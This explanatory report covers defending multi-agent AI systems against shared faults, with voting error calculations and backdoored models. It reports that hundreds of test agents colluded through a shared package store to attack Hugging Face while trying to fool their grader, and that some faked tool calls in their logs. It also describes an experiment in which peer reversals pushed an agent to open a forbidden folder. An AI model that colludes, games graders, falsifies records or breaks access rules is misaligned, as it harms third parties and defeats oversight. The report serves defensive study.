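An attacker doesn't need an insider if all the research agents read the same forged page. The group will then choose the fraudulent seller even if every agent is benign and follows the protocol. Yang and colleagues point out that agents can also make the same mistake because they share a model, a prompt or a search tool.

Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculates how much this matters for a vote. Nine agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong with probability x, independently of the others. The chance that at least five are wrong is

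H(x) = Σ C(9, k) xᵏ(1 − x)⁹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 5 to 9.

For agents that are wrong 20% of the time, H is 2.0%. Now suppose that a common failure occurs with probability q, and that during it each agent is wrong 90% of the time. The majority is then wrong with probability

(1 − q)H(0.2) + qH(0.9).

H(0.9) is 99.9%, so a common failure almost always produces a wrong majority. With q = 5%, the group's error rate is 0.95 × 2.0% + 0.05 × 99.9% = 6.9%. A single agent's error rate rises only from 20% to 23.5%, but the group's more than triples from 2.0%. In Krishnamaneni's own example, q is 10% and the majority is wrong 11.75% of the time.

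Adding voters helps little when agents can fail together. Going from nine voters to 21 lowers the error from 2.0% to 0.1% if all mistakes are independent, but only from 6.9% to 5.1% with the 5% common failure, and no number of voters can bring it much below 5%.

Shared faults also make agreement a poor sign that an answer is right. If all mistakes are independent, a unanimous vote among the nine is wrong about four times in a million. With a 10% chance of a shared failure, a unanimous vote is wrong 24% of the time, slightly more often than a five-to-four vote (21%).

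This affects which cases the laboratory should check by calling the seller. In the example with q = 10%, suppose it can check 24% of cases, using a check that is wrong 2% of the time. Checking first where the calculation predicts the largest gain, which here means the unanimous votes, lowers the error from 11.75% to 6.73%. Checking the same number of cases at random lowers it to 9.41%. The obvious policy of checking the cases where the researchers are most evenly split lowers it only to 9.98%.

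Which votes are best to check depends on how often each agent is wrong during a shared failure. If that rate is 80% instead of 90%, close votes become the best ones to check. The laboratory would need past cases with known outcomes to find out which policy suits it.

A verifier must not share the agents' fault. In the 80% case, Krishnamaneni calculates that checking every vote with a verifier that always fails when the agents do gives an error of 11.80%, compared with 11.57% without checks. A second agent that opens the same forged page is this kind of verifier, but a phone call to a number from an independent directory probably isn't.

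### Mixing models from different makers

The laboratory could reduce some shared faults by using models from several makers. If nine agents share a backdoored model, the attacker controls all nine votes. If three makers each supply three agents and one maker's model is backdoored, the attacker controls only three votes and needs at least two of the other six agents to err for a majority. If each of those six is independently wrong 20% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the attacker succeeds 34% of the time, which is still a high risk.

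Using different models won't help if the fault lies in something they all read, such as a forged page, a misleading instruction from the planner or a tampered database. Suppose half of the 5% common failure comes from the shared model and half from shared web pages. If using models from different makers removes the first half, the majority's error falls from 6.9% to 4.4%. Removing the second half requires different sources.

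Mixing models can make the majority wrong more often if the added models are weaker. If mixing raises the ordinary error rate from 20% to 25%, the majority in this example is wrong 7.3% of the time, more often than before mixing. Models from different makers may also share mistakes because they learn from much of the same public text. To estimate the benefit of mixing, the laboratory would have to measure how often the models fail on the same purchases, rather than count the makers.

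### When most of the agents joined in

In July 2026, a large group of agents at OpenAI misbehaved together without an outside attacker. The company was testing their hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. It had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they discovered that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the store as a message board and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

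Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that graded them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Their written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside the scope of their task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

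Defences that assume an honest majority would have failed on that board, because most of its members took part in the attack. A vote would probably have approved the attack, and a jury of trusted colleagues would have consisted mostly of participants. A detector that flags the least typical agent would have flagged the few that stayed out of it.

However, the agents on the board were a small part of the test. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most a few percent joined the attack. An honest majority in the full population gave no protection, because the agents in contact with one another made the decisions. It is also unclear how many of the others behaved well only because they never found the board.

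The agents also had much in common. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident primarily to one internal research model running with reduced safeguards. Many agents had the same kind of impossible task and the same reason to cheat. These are shared faults of the kind in Krishnamaneni's calculation, but the agents also had days to encourage one another.

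The incident tested none of the defences described here. The agents weren't voting on an answer, and no trust scores or robust aggregation rules protected Hugging Face from them. An exercise in which agents are supposed to break into software also provides little evidence of how often purchasing agents would misbehave. The isolation failed because of a shared component that nobody had regarded as a communication channel.

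A reputation system that scores agents from their logs can be misled if an agent alters those logs, which an agent with enough access may be able to do. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked, so the record showed one command while the computer ran another. All the fakes that METR noticed were small tests.

METR's numbers are estimates. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on the company's public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. METR's remit did not include checking that claim.

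### Teammates that change their minds

One message that OpenAI published reads in part, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This suggests that the agent was following the others, but it can't show whether the agent would have stopped on its own. Researchers at the security company Check Point tried to measure the effect of teammates directly in an experiment.

Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes an experiment in which an agent had to write a financial report. It needed a file from a folder it had been instructed not to open, so the right response was to report the problem and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read updates from ten teammates, all of which the researchers had written in advance. Only the tested agent ran on a language model.

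The teammates first agreed to follow the rule. Some of them then reported that they had reconsidered and opened the folder, without giving reasons or asking the agent to do the same. The agent broke the rule in 44% of runs when no teammate changed course, 74% when four did and 98% when eight did.

Open persuasion, by contrast, made the agent less likely to break the rule. In a related series with a baseline of 33%, the agent broke it in only 9–17% of runs when teammates argued for breaking it, claimed that the restriction was gone or asked for a favour in return. A filter that looks for instructions or suspicious arguments would therefore have flagged these harmless messages and missed the harmful ones.

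Questioning the agent afterwards might not reveal the cause either. In more than 400 violations that followed a reversal, the agent never gave its teammates as a reason, and in about 90% it gave no explanation. To trace the influence, an investigator would need a record of every message the agent had read before it acted.

The exact percentages mean little outside this experiment. Laurmaa works for Check Point, which sells a product for controlling agents, and the article ends by recommending it. He doesn't name the model. The researchers also adjusted the scenario until the agent broke the rule about half the time, which makes it easiest to push either way. An agent that starts firmly against opening the folder might need far more pressure. The steady rise from 44% to 98% is better evidence, because the runs differed only in the number of teammates that reversed. In a follow-up, messages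 from agents that had actually broken the rule had as much influence as the scripted ones.

Eight of ten teammates is a large majority, so this result isn't evidence that one compromised agent could do the same. In an earlier version of the test, a single reversal raised the rate from 33% to 48%. An attacker who controls one agent could try to build on that smaller effect, hoping that each agent it sways will help sway the next.

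Laurmaa recommends enforcing access rules outside the model, which would have kept the folder closed no matter how many teammates abandoned the rule. He also suggests a review whenever several agents abandon the same rule within a short time. This would catch a spreading compromise, but it would also raise a false alarm when the laboratory's staff had changed the rule and the agents were correctly relaying the change.
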